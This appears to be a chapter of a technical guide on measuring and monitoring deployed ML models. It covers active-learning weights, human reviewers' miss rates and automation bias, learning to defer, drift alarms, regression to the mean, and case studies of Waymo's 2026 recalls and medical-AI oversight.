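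Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, suggest choosing each case at random with a fixed probability, and otherwise by the selection rule, so that every case has a chance of being labelled. If very few cases are chosen at random, though, the estimate is imprecise. If the developer in the example labelled 90 uncertain cases and only 10 confident ones, each confident label would have a weight of 90, and one error among them would add 9 percentage points to the estimated error rate. The estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would be about 4 percentage points, nearly twice that of 100 random labels.

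### Weights for cases chosen one at a time

In the example, the developer knew each case's overall chance of selection in advance. In active learning, the chances change after every label, and a case can't be selected twice, so plain inverse weights give the wrong answer. Suppose a developer labels a pool of two cases in random order, and one of them is an error. The first case labelled had a 1/2 chance of selection and gets a weight of 1. The second was then certain to be selected and gets a weight of 1/2. Averaging the weighted errors over the two labels gives an error rate of 50% if the error came first and 25% if it came second. The two orders are equally likely, so the estimate averages 37.5%, although the developer has labelled both cases and the true rate is 50%.

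Farquhar and colleagues derived weights that remove this bias. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N cases,

weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

Here q is the chance that the case would be selected at that step. The weight is 1 if every remaining case had the same chance. It is also 1 for every case once the whole pool has labels, which solves the problem in the two-case example. With 100 labels from a pool of 1,000, the first case selected gets a weight of 0.28 if its chance of selection was five times what it would be under random selection, and 1.90 if its chance was half. The developer has to record q at each selection, because it is hard to reconstruct after the model has changed.

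The best chances for measuring error are different from the best ones for training. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if each case's chance of selection were proportional to its actual loss, the weighted estimate would exactly equal the average loss over the pool, however few labels it used. Nobody can do this without already knowing the labels, so Kossen and colleagues estimate each case's loss with a second model. To measure accuracy, they make the chance of selection proportional to

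1 − (the second model's probability for the first model's answer)

If the second model gives two of the first model's answers probabilities of 70% and 99%, the case with the 70% answer is 30 times as likely to be selected. The researchers advise against using the model under test as the second model, because it would always agree with itself and give its own confident mistakes a low chance of selection. They recommend a different type of model or an ensemble, retrained as test labels arrive. If the second model makes the same mistake as the first, the estimate remains unbiased, but the mistake will rarely appear in the sample and will have a large weight when it does.

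These weights correct only for how the developer chose cases from the pool. They can't correct for wrong labels or for a shift after the pool was collected.

### Whether to use the weights in training

The same weights can go into the training loss, so that the model learns from the mix of cases it will receive in use. Farquhar and colleagues found that this helped a straight-line model fitted to curved data. A straight line can't fit every case in such data, so giving unusual cases too much weight pulled it away from the rest.

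For neural networks that classified images of digits and clothing, the weights made no difference or made the results slightly worse. The researchers think this is because the weights removed only one of two biases that had been partly cancelling out. Selecting hard examples makes the loss too high, which the weights correct, but a network's loss on its training examples is also too low because it has fitted them closely. The result also agrees with Byrd and Lipton's finding that example weights have little lasting effect on networks that can fit all their training data. A developer using neural networks should therefore usually apply the weights when measuring error but not when training.

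## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Human reviewers usually decide the cases on which a deployed model abstains and check a sample of the cases it answered. Deciding the abstained cases corrects errors where the model was already unsure. Checking answered cases can also reveal errors the model made with confidence, which nobody would otherwise look at.

### Review capacity

Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases and would get 100 of them wrong. Reviewers have time for 200 cases, and those the abstention threshold sends them contain 60 of the errors. If they catch 70% of those, they correct 42 errors and 58 remain. Reviewers saw 18 of these and missed them, and the other 40 are among the 9,800 cases that no person saw.

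The threshold in this example works well, since 200 random cases would contain only 2 errors on average. But even perfect reviewers would leave 40 errors uncorrected.

Checking the model's answers finds far fewer errors per hour. The 9,800 answered cases have an error rate of 0.41%, so a random sample of 200 contains 0.8 errors on average. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors would find none in 56% of such samples. A much larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the error rate, but it would be too low, at about 0.29%, because reviewers miss 30% of the errors. A developer who knows the catch rate can correct the estimate by dividing it by that rate (0.29% ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.41%).

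A distribution shift can also overload the reviewers. Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases and unfamiliar inputs raise its abstention rate from 2% to 10%. Reviewers who have time for 200 cases now receive 1,000. Either the cases wait, or reviewers spend a fifth as long on each, or the developer lowers the confidence threshold and the model answers cases where its confidence is low.

### Rare targets

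The catch rate depends on how common errors are, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to this in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between searches in which about half of the displays contained a target and searches in which 1–30% did, most often 2–5%. Rarity had no clear effect on how well people could tell targets from other items, but it raised the amount of evidence they needed before reporting a target. The average increase was 1.8 standard deviations, which may be too high because smaller studies tended to report larger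 shifts. Professionals and novices did not clearly differ.

A simple model shows how such a shift causes misses. Suppose the evidence for a target averages 2 when a display contains one and 0 when it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Someone who reports a target whenever the evidence exceeds 1 will miss 16% of targets and give false alarms on 16% of displays without one. Moving the threshold to 1.5 increases misses to 31% and reduces false alarms to 7%. If only 1% of displays contain a target, a threshold of 3.3 gives the fewest total errors but misses 90% of targets. A classifier trained to minimize average loss misses many cases of a rare class for the same reason.

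In the capacity example, 30% of the abstained cases contain an error, compared with 0.41% of the answered ones. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors in the abstained cases will therefore probably catch a smaller share in the answered ones. The experiments include few rates below 1%, but an airport security game gives some idea of what can happen at lower rates. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of targets from kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of targets from the 30 kinds that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see.

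The effect does not appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every display whether they were right, perhaps because the feedback mostly confirmed that there was nothing to find. Many reviewers get no such feedback at work, so laboratory results may overstate the problem.

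When people sort items one at a time without feedback and one category becomes rare, they sometimes start to include more borderline items in it. A content moderator might similarly start removing milder posts as harmful ones become less common.

### Adding known targets

Several plausible remedies for missed rare targets have failed. They include showing searchers which parts of a display they had not looked at, splitting the display in two, and making people wait before they answer (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Having two people search gave mixed results. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to lapses of attention, which might explain why changing the display does little.

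Adding known targets to the work has been more successful. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a T among L-like shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. For about half of the students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out after each response. These students then found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. For the other students, putting the extra displays in a single block, with a T in half of them, worked about as well.

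The benefit of planting targets in extra displays did not carry over well to other targets. When people searched for both a T and an O, their improvement on each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Eye tracking showed that the extra displays drew people's gaze towards shapes like the planted letter but did not make them inspect more items. Planting examples of known failures in a reviewer's queue may therefore do little to help the reviewer catch failures that nobody has thought of.

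It is also uncertain how well the method works outside the laboratory. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over double reading, in which two people examine each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce misses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms.

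Planting known errors is still a useful way to measure what share of errors reviewers catch. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage, mainly to train and test staff. But reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of unfamiliar kinds of error than of planted ones.

### Following a wrong suggestion

Reviewers who see a model's answer may copy its mistakes, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, showing them suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

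| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that these figures do not apply directly to practice, because the system was simulated. The comparison is also between different mammograms. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder to rate, that would explain part of the gap.

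AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment in which 10 readers examined 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with prompts from a commercial AI tool. On 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at these images slightly less closely when using the tool. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues.

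Unaided, the readers missed about 29% of the cancers that the tool missed. When they could see that the tool had marked nothing, they missed about 61%. This undermines a common reason for combining a person with a model, that each should catch the other's mistakes.

The overall effect also depends on how often the tool is right. If it misses 20 of every 100 cancers, a 32-point drop in sensitivity on those 20 means readers miss 6.4 more cancers. To make up for that, the tool would have to raise their sensitivity by 8 points on the other 80. AI support does not always raise sensitivity. The Radiological Society of North America describes a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. Their overall accuracy was higher with AI support, but there was no evidence of a difference in their mean sensitivity. Under a distribution shift, the tool may also miss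 cancers more often, and readers who already trust it may not notice.

Readers seem to resist a tool's false alarms more easily than its misses. In the 2026 experiment, their specificity on healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked was 21% unaided and 39% with the tool. But some readers do follow false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some with false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. In a study from Milan, readers followed deliberately wrong advice about a third of the time, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

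A hospital can reduce this influence by recording the reader's decision before revealing the model's. Another person can then review any disagreements, although knowing which opinion came from the model may still sway that person.

### Learning to defer

Using an uncertainty threshold to choose which predictions a person reviews doesn't account for whether the person would do better than the model. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of reading a blurred scan correctly and a radiologist has a 62% chance. On a clearer scan, the model has an 85% chance and the radiologist 99%. The threshold would send the blurred scan for review first, but review would raise the chance of a correct reading by 14 percentage points for the clearer scan and only 2 for the blurred one.

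Learning to defer trains a model to make this comparison. If all errors are equally bad, Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the best rule is to

defer if (the person's chance of being right) ≥ (the model's highest class probability)

When reviewers have limited time, the model needs a stricter rule for deferring cases. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) includes a version that adds a fixed penalty for each consultation. With a penalty equal to a 5-point loss of accuracy, the model would decide the blurred scan itself and defer the clearer one. A developer could raise the penalty until reviewers have time for all the deferred cases.

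Mozannar and Sontag train the rule by treating "defer" as an extra class. The loss on each example is

−ln(probability given to the true class) − (1 if the person was right, otherwise 0) × ln(probability given to "defer")

The model's output probabilities, including the one for "defer", add up to 1. Suppose two classes have true probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the reviewer is right 90% of the time. The loss is lowest when the outputs are in the ratio 0.7 : 0.3 : 0.9, which gives 37%, 16% and 47%. "Defer" has the highest probability, so the model passes the case to the reviewer.

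Training the classifier and the deferral rule together can also let a simple model ignore cases that the person handles well. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, the person is always right about the larger of two groups. A linear classifier trained alone has to account for both groups and may fit neither. Trained with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the person and fit only the smaller one. In simulations of a similar situation, joint training raised the combined accuracy by 6.4 points compared with training separate models of the classifier's and the person's confidence.

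The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the researchers simulated an average person from real people's labels. This simulated person was right 95.2% of the time overall, but only 91.0% on cats.

| Method | Share deferred | Accuracy on the model's answers | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained together | 48% | 99.2% | 96.3% |
| Separate confidence scores | 21% | 96.1% | 95.1% |

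Training together gained 1.2 points but used more than twice as much human work. The system with separate scores was no more accurate than the simulated person alone.

Good combined accuracy can also hide harm to one group. In another experiment, a classifier for hate speech and offensive language in tweets could defer to a simulated person who was equally accurate for all authors. The false-alarm rate was higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets, by 23 percentage points with the classifier alone, 3 with the person alone, and 45 with a system that deferred by comparing confidence. The researchers' own method did not significantly reduce this gap. A developer therefore needs to check the combined system on each group, even after checking the model and the reviewers separately.

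Learning to defer, which trains a rule for sending cases to a human reviewer, is vulnerable to changes in the reviewer's behavior as well as in the data. The rule is trained on the reviewer's past decisions, but the reviewer may decide differently once the system sends mostly difficult cases or shows the model's prediction.

### Shared decisions in breast screening

One of the best-known medical versions is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research. It learns when to rely on an existing AI model's reading of an image and when to defer to clinicians. On a large set of past British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with double reading, without missing more cancers. Its decisions were hypothetical, and the clinicians had already recorded their opinions, so the system could not have influenced those opinions.

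More recent research examines what happens after a person and a model disagree. In British screening, two people read each mammogram, and an arbitration panel may settle disagreements. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) tested AI as the second reader on past data from 50,000 women at two centres. Twenty-two readers then arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. In this study, sensitivity and specificity after arbitration were no worse than with two human readers, within a 5% margin.

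Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* reports that arbitration panels filtered out false positives but occasionally overruled the AI on cancers it had detected. A model that finds cancers people tend to miss will help less if people who tend to miss the same cancers make the final decision.

ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* describes a larger analysis of 115,973 past scans from five British screening programmes. The detection rate was 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader alone. That comparison leaves out the second human reader, who would also have found some of the extra cancers. Because both analyses used past scans, they can't show how readers' behaviour would change after months of working with the AI.

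### Outcomes that nobody sees

Errors can be missing from past data when a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome, which is called the selective labels problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women at a screening clinic have cancer. The clinic calls back 50 women for further tests, including 7 of the 10. If it records a cancer only when those tests confirm one, its records show 7 cancers and no misses. Its sensitivity appears to be 100%, but it actually caught only 70% of the cancers.

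A new model trained on these records would learn to treat scans like the three missed ones as healthy. A better model that flagged all three would appear to raise three false alarms. Reweighting can't solve this, because the women who were not called back had no chance of getting the test. Learning to defer is also affected, because Mozannar and Sontag's method needs the true outcome for every training case.

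Longer follow-up recovers some of the missing outcomes. If two of the three cancers cause symptoms within a few years, the estimated sensitivity falls to 7 out of 9, or 78%, which is closer to the truth. The study of 50,000 women had long-term follow-up partly for this reason. In the larger British analysis, the AI detected about 25% of interval cancers, which appear between screenings. Without follow-up, those detections would have counted as false positives.

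Comparing reviewers can also reveal missed cases. Suppose a clinic assigns scans to two readers at random. The first calls back 5% of women and finds 7 cancers per 1,000 women screened, while the second calls back 10% and finds 8. If there are enough scans to rule out chance, the first reader must be missing at least 1 cancer per 1,000.

Some organisations can collect the missing outcomes. A lender doesn't normally learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, but it can approve a small random share of those it would otherwise refuse and see whether they repay. Doctors can't order random biopsies so easily, because a biopsy can harm a healthy patient.

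### Oversight after launch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all involved doctors during development and testing, but none described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight ends as soon as the software goes live.

That conclusion is too strong, because a hospital may have oversight that its published study does not mention. None of the 12 studies describes oversight. If they were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 22% of such studies describe it, but the share of hospitals that have it could be much higher. For example, if half of the deployments had formal oversight and a third of their studies mentioned it, a review of 12 studies would find no mention 11% of the time.

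Published studies are also a poor guide to what most hospitals do. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found peer-reviewed publications for only 12 of the 1,357 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, so for nearly all the devices, the search found no article that could have described oversight.

More direct evidence comes from *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026), which applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service. At launch, preparations for monitoring the system and for deciding when to stop using it were among the less complete items, while data governance and procurement were more complete. This is weak evidence about hospitals in general, because the study covered only two deployments and didn't check whether different assessors would give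 the same scores. But it does suggest that some of what published studies leave out is also missing in practice. Another recurring problem was unclear procedures for when a clinician disagreed with the AI, so a reviewer who caught an error might not have known where to report it.

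## Telling a real shift, or a real repair, from chance

A deployed model's metrics go up and down every week, and the people who monitor it have to decide which changes need a response. A bad week may be due to chance, and so may an improvement after a repair. Even a real change in the data may be harmless.

### Alarms that watch inputs and outputs

Drift alarms compare recent cases with older ones. The easiest kind to run uses only the inputs, so it needs no labels. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several ways of doing this with two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution.

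One such test for a single measurement, such as patients' ages, is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every age, it calculates the share of each sample at or below that age, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. With 1,000 cases in each sample and no shift, the largest gap exceeds 6.1 percentage points only 5% of the time, so the test flags a bigger gap as a possible shift.

Images contain thousands of pixels, so the researchers first reduced each image to a short list of numbers. They tested each number separately and divided the allowed 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 32 numbers, at least one must show a gap of more than about 8.5 points.

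Another method is to train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time on inputs held out from its training. An accuracy of 54% on 1,000 held-out inputs would be hard to explain by chance.

In these experiments, on handwritten digits and small photographs, the best short list was the output of a classifier trained on the original task. A developer can therefore often detect a shift by watching the model's own predictions. Theory supports this for label shift if the classifier can tell the classes apart well enough. The method also worked surprisingly well for other kinds of shift.

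Tests on a model's inputs or outputs can't detect a pure concept shift, such as the one caused when the bank changed the wording of its security warnings. They also raise alarms when the model still works well. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example with two well-separated classes, in which the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. Any reasonable input test would detect this change, but the error rate of the boundary that was best for the old mix rises only from 2.1% to 3.0%.

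Larger samples make this problem worse. With 100,000 cases per sample instead of 1,000, a gap of 0.6 percentage points is enough for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to detect a shift. The data in a busy system will almost always have changed by that much since the training data were collected, if only because of the season.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a check for whether a shift is harmful that requires little labelling. The classifier that separates new inputs from old ones picks out the inputs it is most certain are new, and people label those. The developer then measures how often the deployed model gets them wrong. Because these are the most unusual new inputs, this error rate may be much higher than the rate on all new inputs.

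*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tries to detect failures by tracking disagreement between models instead of using new labels. Its method provably resists false alarms from shifts that don't reduce the model's performance, but it cannot detect pure concept shift without new labels.

### Alarms that watch errors

Measuring the error rate on labelled cases avoids both problems, since it detects any shift that makes the model worse and no others. But the labels can take years to arrive.

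Repeated checking also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a team tests each week's errors at the usual 5% level. If nothing ever changes, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Dividing the 5% by 52 would fix this for separate weekly tests, but the team would have to decide in advance how many times to look. If each test also included all the earlier data, the correction would be stricter than necessary, because the tests would share data.

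Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that stays valid however often anyone looks. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a tolerance, the largest increase in the error rate that the team is willing to ignore.
2. Use labelled old cases to calculate an upper confidence bound on the old error rate.
3. As new labels arrive, keep updating a lower confidence bound on the new error rate.
4. Raise the alarm if

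lower bound on new error > upper bound on old error + tolerance

An ordinary lower confidence bound is reliable only at one sample size, chosen beforehand, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence, which is wide enough to hold at every sample size at once. If the increase never exceeds the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a limit such as 5%, even if the test runs forever. This holds even if the new cases keep drifting and labels arrive late and in batches.

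For example, suppose a model got 5% of 10,000 old cases wrong, which puts the upper bound on its old error rate at about 5.4%. With a tolerance of 2 points, the alarm goes off when the lower bound on the new error rate passes 7.4%. If the true rate has jumped to 10%, a single test planned in advance would need roughly 520 new labels to trigger the alarm, and a typical confidence sequence would need about 1,260. At 400 labels a week, being able to check at any time adds about two weeks.

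Small increases take much longer to detect. If the rate had risen to only 8%, the confidence sequence would need about 21,000 labels, or a year's worth. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay grows as the increase in loss gets smaller. This is why the monitor that Priye and colleagues tested so rarely detected a 2.5% concept shift.

A late shift takes even longer to detect, because the test uses the average error since monitoring began. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 10% after 20 weeks, the average takes another 19 weeks to reach 7.4%. One solution is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. With so many tests, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the developer has to choose the average time until one does.

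*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also limits false alarms while trying to detect harmful shifts sooner. Prediction-powered methods stretch a small number of labels by combining them with guesses:

estimated error = (average guessed error over all cases) + (average of true error − guessed error over labelled cases)

If a second model predicts an error rate of 6% across all the recent cases, but its predictions are 2 points too low on the labelled ones, the corrected estimate is 8%. More accurate predictions need less correction from the labels, so the estimate is more precise.

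A rare group barely affects the overall error rate, so it needs its own test and its own labels.

### Regression to the mean after an alarm

Suppose a model has a steady error rate of 5% and the team labels 400 random cases a week. The team finds 20 errors in an average week, and chance gives the weekly rate a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. The worst of 52 weeks should be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, or about 7.5% (30 errors).

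The chance of at least one week with 30 or more errors in a year is 63%, although the chance in any given week is only 2%. A team that looked at such a week alone would think something had happened. If the team then retrains the model and the retraining does nothing, the error rate will still fall back to about 5%, and the retraining will appear to have removed a third of the errors.

The same thing would have happened if the team had changed a threshold or replaced a reviewer. Any action taken because of an unusually bad week will tend to look successful, so a team that acts after every bad week may become confident in repairs that have no effect.

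The team can avoid the mistake by collecting fresh data before it changes anything. If the true error rate is still 5%, a second sample of 400 cases has only a 2% chance of containing 30 or more errors, so a second bad result is much better evidence of a shift. The before-and-after comparison should then leave out the first sample, because the error rate tends to fall after an unusually bad week even if nothing is repaired.

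Keeping the old model running alongside the new one gives better evidence, because any other change affects both. If both predict the same fresh cases, only the cases that exactly one of them gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose that, out of 2,000 cases, both models get the same 60 wrong, the old model alone gets 40 wrong, and the new model alone gets 20 wrong.

| Comparison | Old error rate | New error rate | Difference | Standard error |
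|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 2,000 cases | 5% | 4% | 1 point | 0.39 points |
| Separate samples of 2,000 | 5% | 4% | 1 point | 0.66 points |

On the same cases, the difference is 2.6 standard errors, which is good evidence of an improvement. On separate samples it is 1.5, which chance could easily produce.

Developers cannot always compare two versions of a model on the same cases. Two versions of a driving system cannot both steer the same car, and each version's decisions affect the situations it encounters next. The developer can instead assign the versions to cars at random and run both over the same period, though the standard error is then larger.

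The team should also decide beforehand how large an improvement would count as a repair and how long to measure it. Otherwise it could stop measuring at the first good week and mistake chance variation for a repair, as it could by starting from the worst week.

### Waymo's freeway recalls

Outsiders judging a repair rarely have any of these safeguards. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, changed its robotaxis' software twice in 2026 after they drove into closed freeway lanes, and it was still looking for a full remedy in November. Waymo describes the first repair in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. For the later events, the table follows two reports of the next filing, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty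 Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, five of them on April 19, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| June 8 | Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
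| June 16–29 | Waymo updates the software, and freeway driving starts to resume on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed lanes |
| November 6 | Waymo updates the software again to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three cars enter lanes closed for construction |
| November 19 | Waymo files a new recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in mid-November, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy and said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. On the same day as the closed-lane recall, Waymo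 filed a second recall over how its cars respond to police directing traffic by hand.

The eleven incidents from October 1 to November 9 show that the June update did not eliminate the problem. Even one incident would have shown this. It is harder to tell whether the update reduced the problem.

The first difficulty is that the incidents come in clusters. Knutsson, in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, dates the start of public freeway rides to November 2025, about 26 weeks before the May incidents. Waymo's filing describes 13 entries in that time, or one every two weeks, but they happened on only three days, or one such day about every nine weeks. Seven cars that meet the same badly marked closure on the same day are closer to one test of the software than to seven.

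A quiet period would mean different things under these two counts. Suppose that no car had entered a closed lane in the 14 weeks from June 25 to the end of September, which the later count doesn't cover because it starts on October 1. By the rule of three, the rate could still have been as high as 3 in 14 weeks, or about one every five weeks. If every car fails independently, that would be good evidence that the update had cut the rate by more than half. But if failures come in clusters, it would be compatible with no improvement, because at an unchanged rate of three bad days every 26 weeks there would still be a 20% chance of 14 clean weeks.

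The same issue affects the November 6 update. Rivers describes the three cars as entering an active construction zone together. If they count as one incident, the earlier rate of eight incidents in 37 days gives an almost 50% chance of at least one in the next three days. Counting them as three independent incidents could make the update seem to have made things worse, because the chance of three or more would be only 3%.

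Exposure also changed. Eleven incidents in under six weeks is almost four times the spring rate, an increase that independent incidents at a constant rate would produce less than once in 1,000 times. Clustering makes the increase less surprising, but the cars may also have met more closed lanes. The November recall covered 16% more vehicles than the June one, though the two populations are not quite comparable because the later recall included a newer generation of the system. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that Waymo was expanding to more than 20 cities. The most useful measure would be the share of encountered closed lanes that the cars entered, which the incident counts do not provide.

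Finally, the incidents may have had different causes. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise signs at closed ramps. For the Bay Area, Waymo blamed a failure to recognise the construction zone, too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The June update addressed both faults, and it could have fixed one completely while the other continued. Waymo also says in its filing that it considered "other events" when it restricted freeway driving in May, so the count of 13 may be too low.

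The regulator may still have been right to act when it did, because collecting enough incidents for a reliable estimate could have meant letting more cars drive among construction workers.

### School buses after an earlier repair

Waymo's cars had another problem that continued after a repair. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars are designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

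This is good evidence of a real change. Waymo noticed a higher rate of such events, and its engineers also found a mechanism that explained why they had begun with that release, so the evidence doesn't depend only on counting. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. It knew of no collisions related to the fault and 12 citations, all from the period between September 25 and November 14.

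Incidents continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, is examining incidents with school buses in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026. According to CBT News, the Austin school district counted 19 violations, some of them after the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the federal regulator opened a recall query in November, an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. The regulator said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update.

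That may not mean the repair failed, because the two periods differed in length. The faulty software was in wide use for about 9 weeks before the update was complete, and the query came about 50 weeks after that. Suppose that 60% of the incidents happened after the update. If they were spread over the whole 50 weeks, the weekly rate fell by 73%. If they all happened in the first 15 weeks, by the start of March, the rate in those weeks was only 10% lower than before the update.

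The second possibility matters because Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the regulator keeps the total number of incidents confidential, and that a query is not a finding that the repair failed. Citations are also an incomplete measure of how often the cars pass buses. Fewer buses ran during school holidays, and publicity may have made schools more likely to report violations.

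### What the filings and crash record leave open

These cases look like the failures on rare inputs described in earlier sections, but public records do not show whether a trained component was at fault. Both of Waymo's filings leave the cause field blank, though they describe what the cars did and, in general terms, what the updates changed. A perception model trained on too few construction zones could fail to recognise one, but a rule written by an engineer could just as easily give a hazard the wrong priority.

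The school-bus fault may not have been distribution shift in the usual sense either, since it began when Waymo changed the software, not when the roads changed. But changing one part of a system can cause a shift for another. When the new prediction method changed the estimates of what buses and other vehicles would do, the part that decided whether to yield received different inputs.

Waymo's overall crash record is very good by its own figures. In June it reported more than 170 million autonomous miles and a 13-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes, according to the American Bazaar. Rivers gives a later company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both figures can be true despite the recalls, because driving into a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash, however dangerous it was.

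The lack of injuries in the eleven closed-lane incidents is weak evidence that such incidents are safe. Even if they were independent, the chance of injury in each could be as high as 24%, and the three on November 9 probably were not independent.

### Tracking medical AI in hospitals

Medical AI needs the same kind of follow-up, but American hospitals have no common way to do it. In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, head of the medical device safety nonprofit ECRI, said it had a contract from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to help develop one. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that the aim is to measure how AI devices perform over time where clinicians use them. ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and Schabacker gave no timetable.

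ECRI's existing network for reporting problems with medical devices now also accepts reports about AI, and has begun to receive them. Such a network can reveal faults that nobody was looking for. But like the counts of Waymo's incidents, its reports will not show how many times a device worked correctly. More reports could mean that the device has got worse, that more hospitals use it, or that more staff know where to report. The planned measurements would be more useful for distinguishing these causes if they recorded every use of a device and the true outcome for a random sample of those uses.

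Schabacker also wants hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to intervene when a device fails, including who can override it, suspend it across a unit and decide when it is safe to use again. The last decision is the most exposed to regression to the mean, because a device that staff suspended after a bad month will probably look better in the next test even if nobody has repaired it.

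Comparing hospitals carries the same risk as comparing weeks, but pooling their results would make a change that affects all of them easier to see. If 52 hospitals each checked 400 cases from a device with a 5% error rate, the pooled rate would have a standard error of 0.15 percentage points, so a rise of half a point across all the hospitals would stand out. A problem at one hospital would raise the pooled rate very little, and confirming it would require a fresh sample from that hospital.

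## How far to change a model on new evidence

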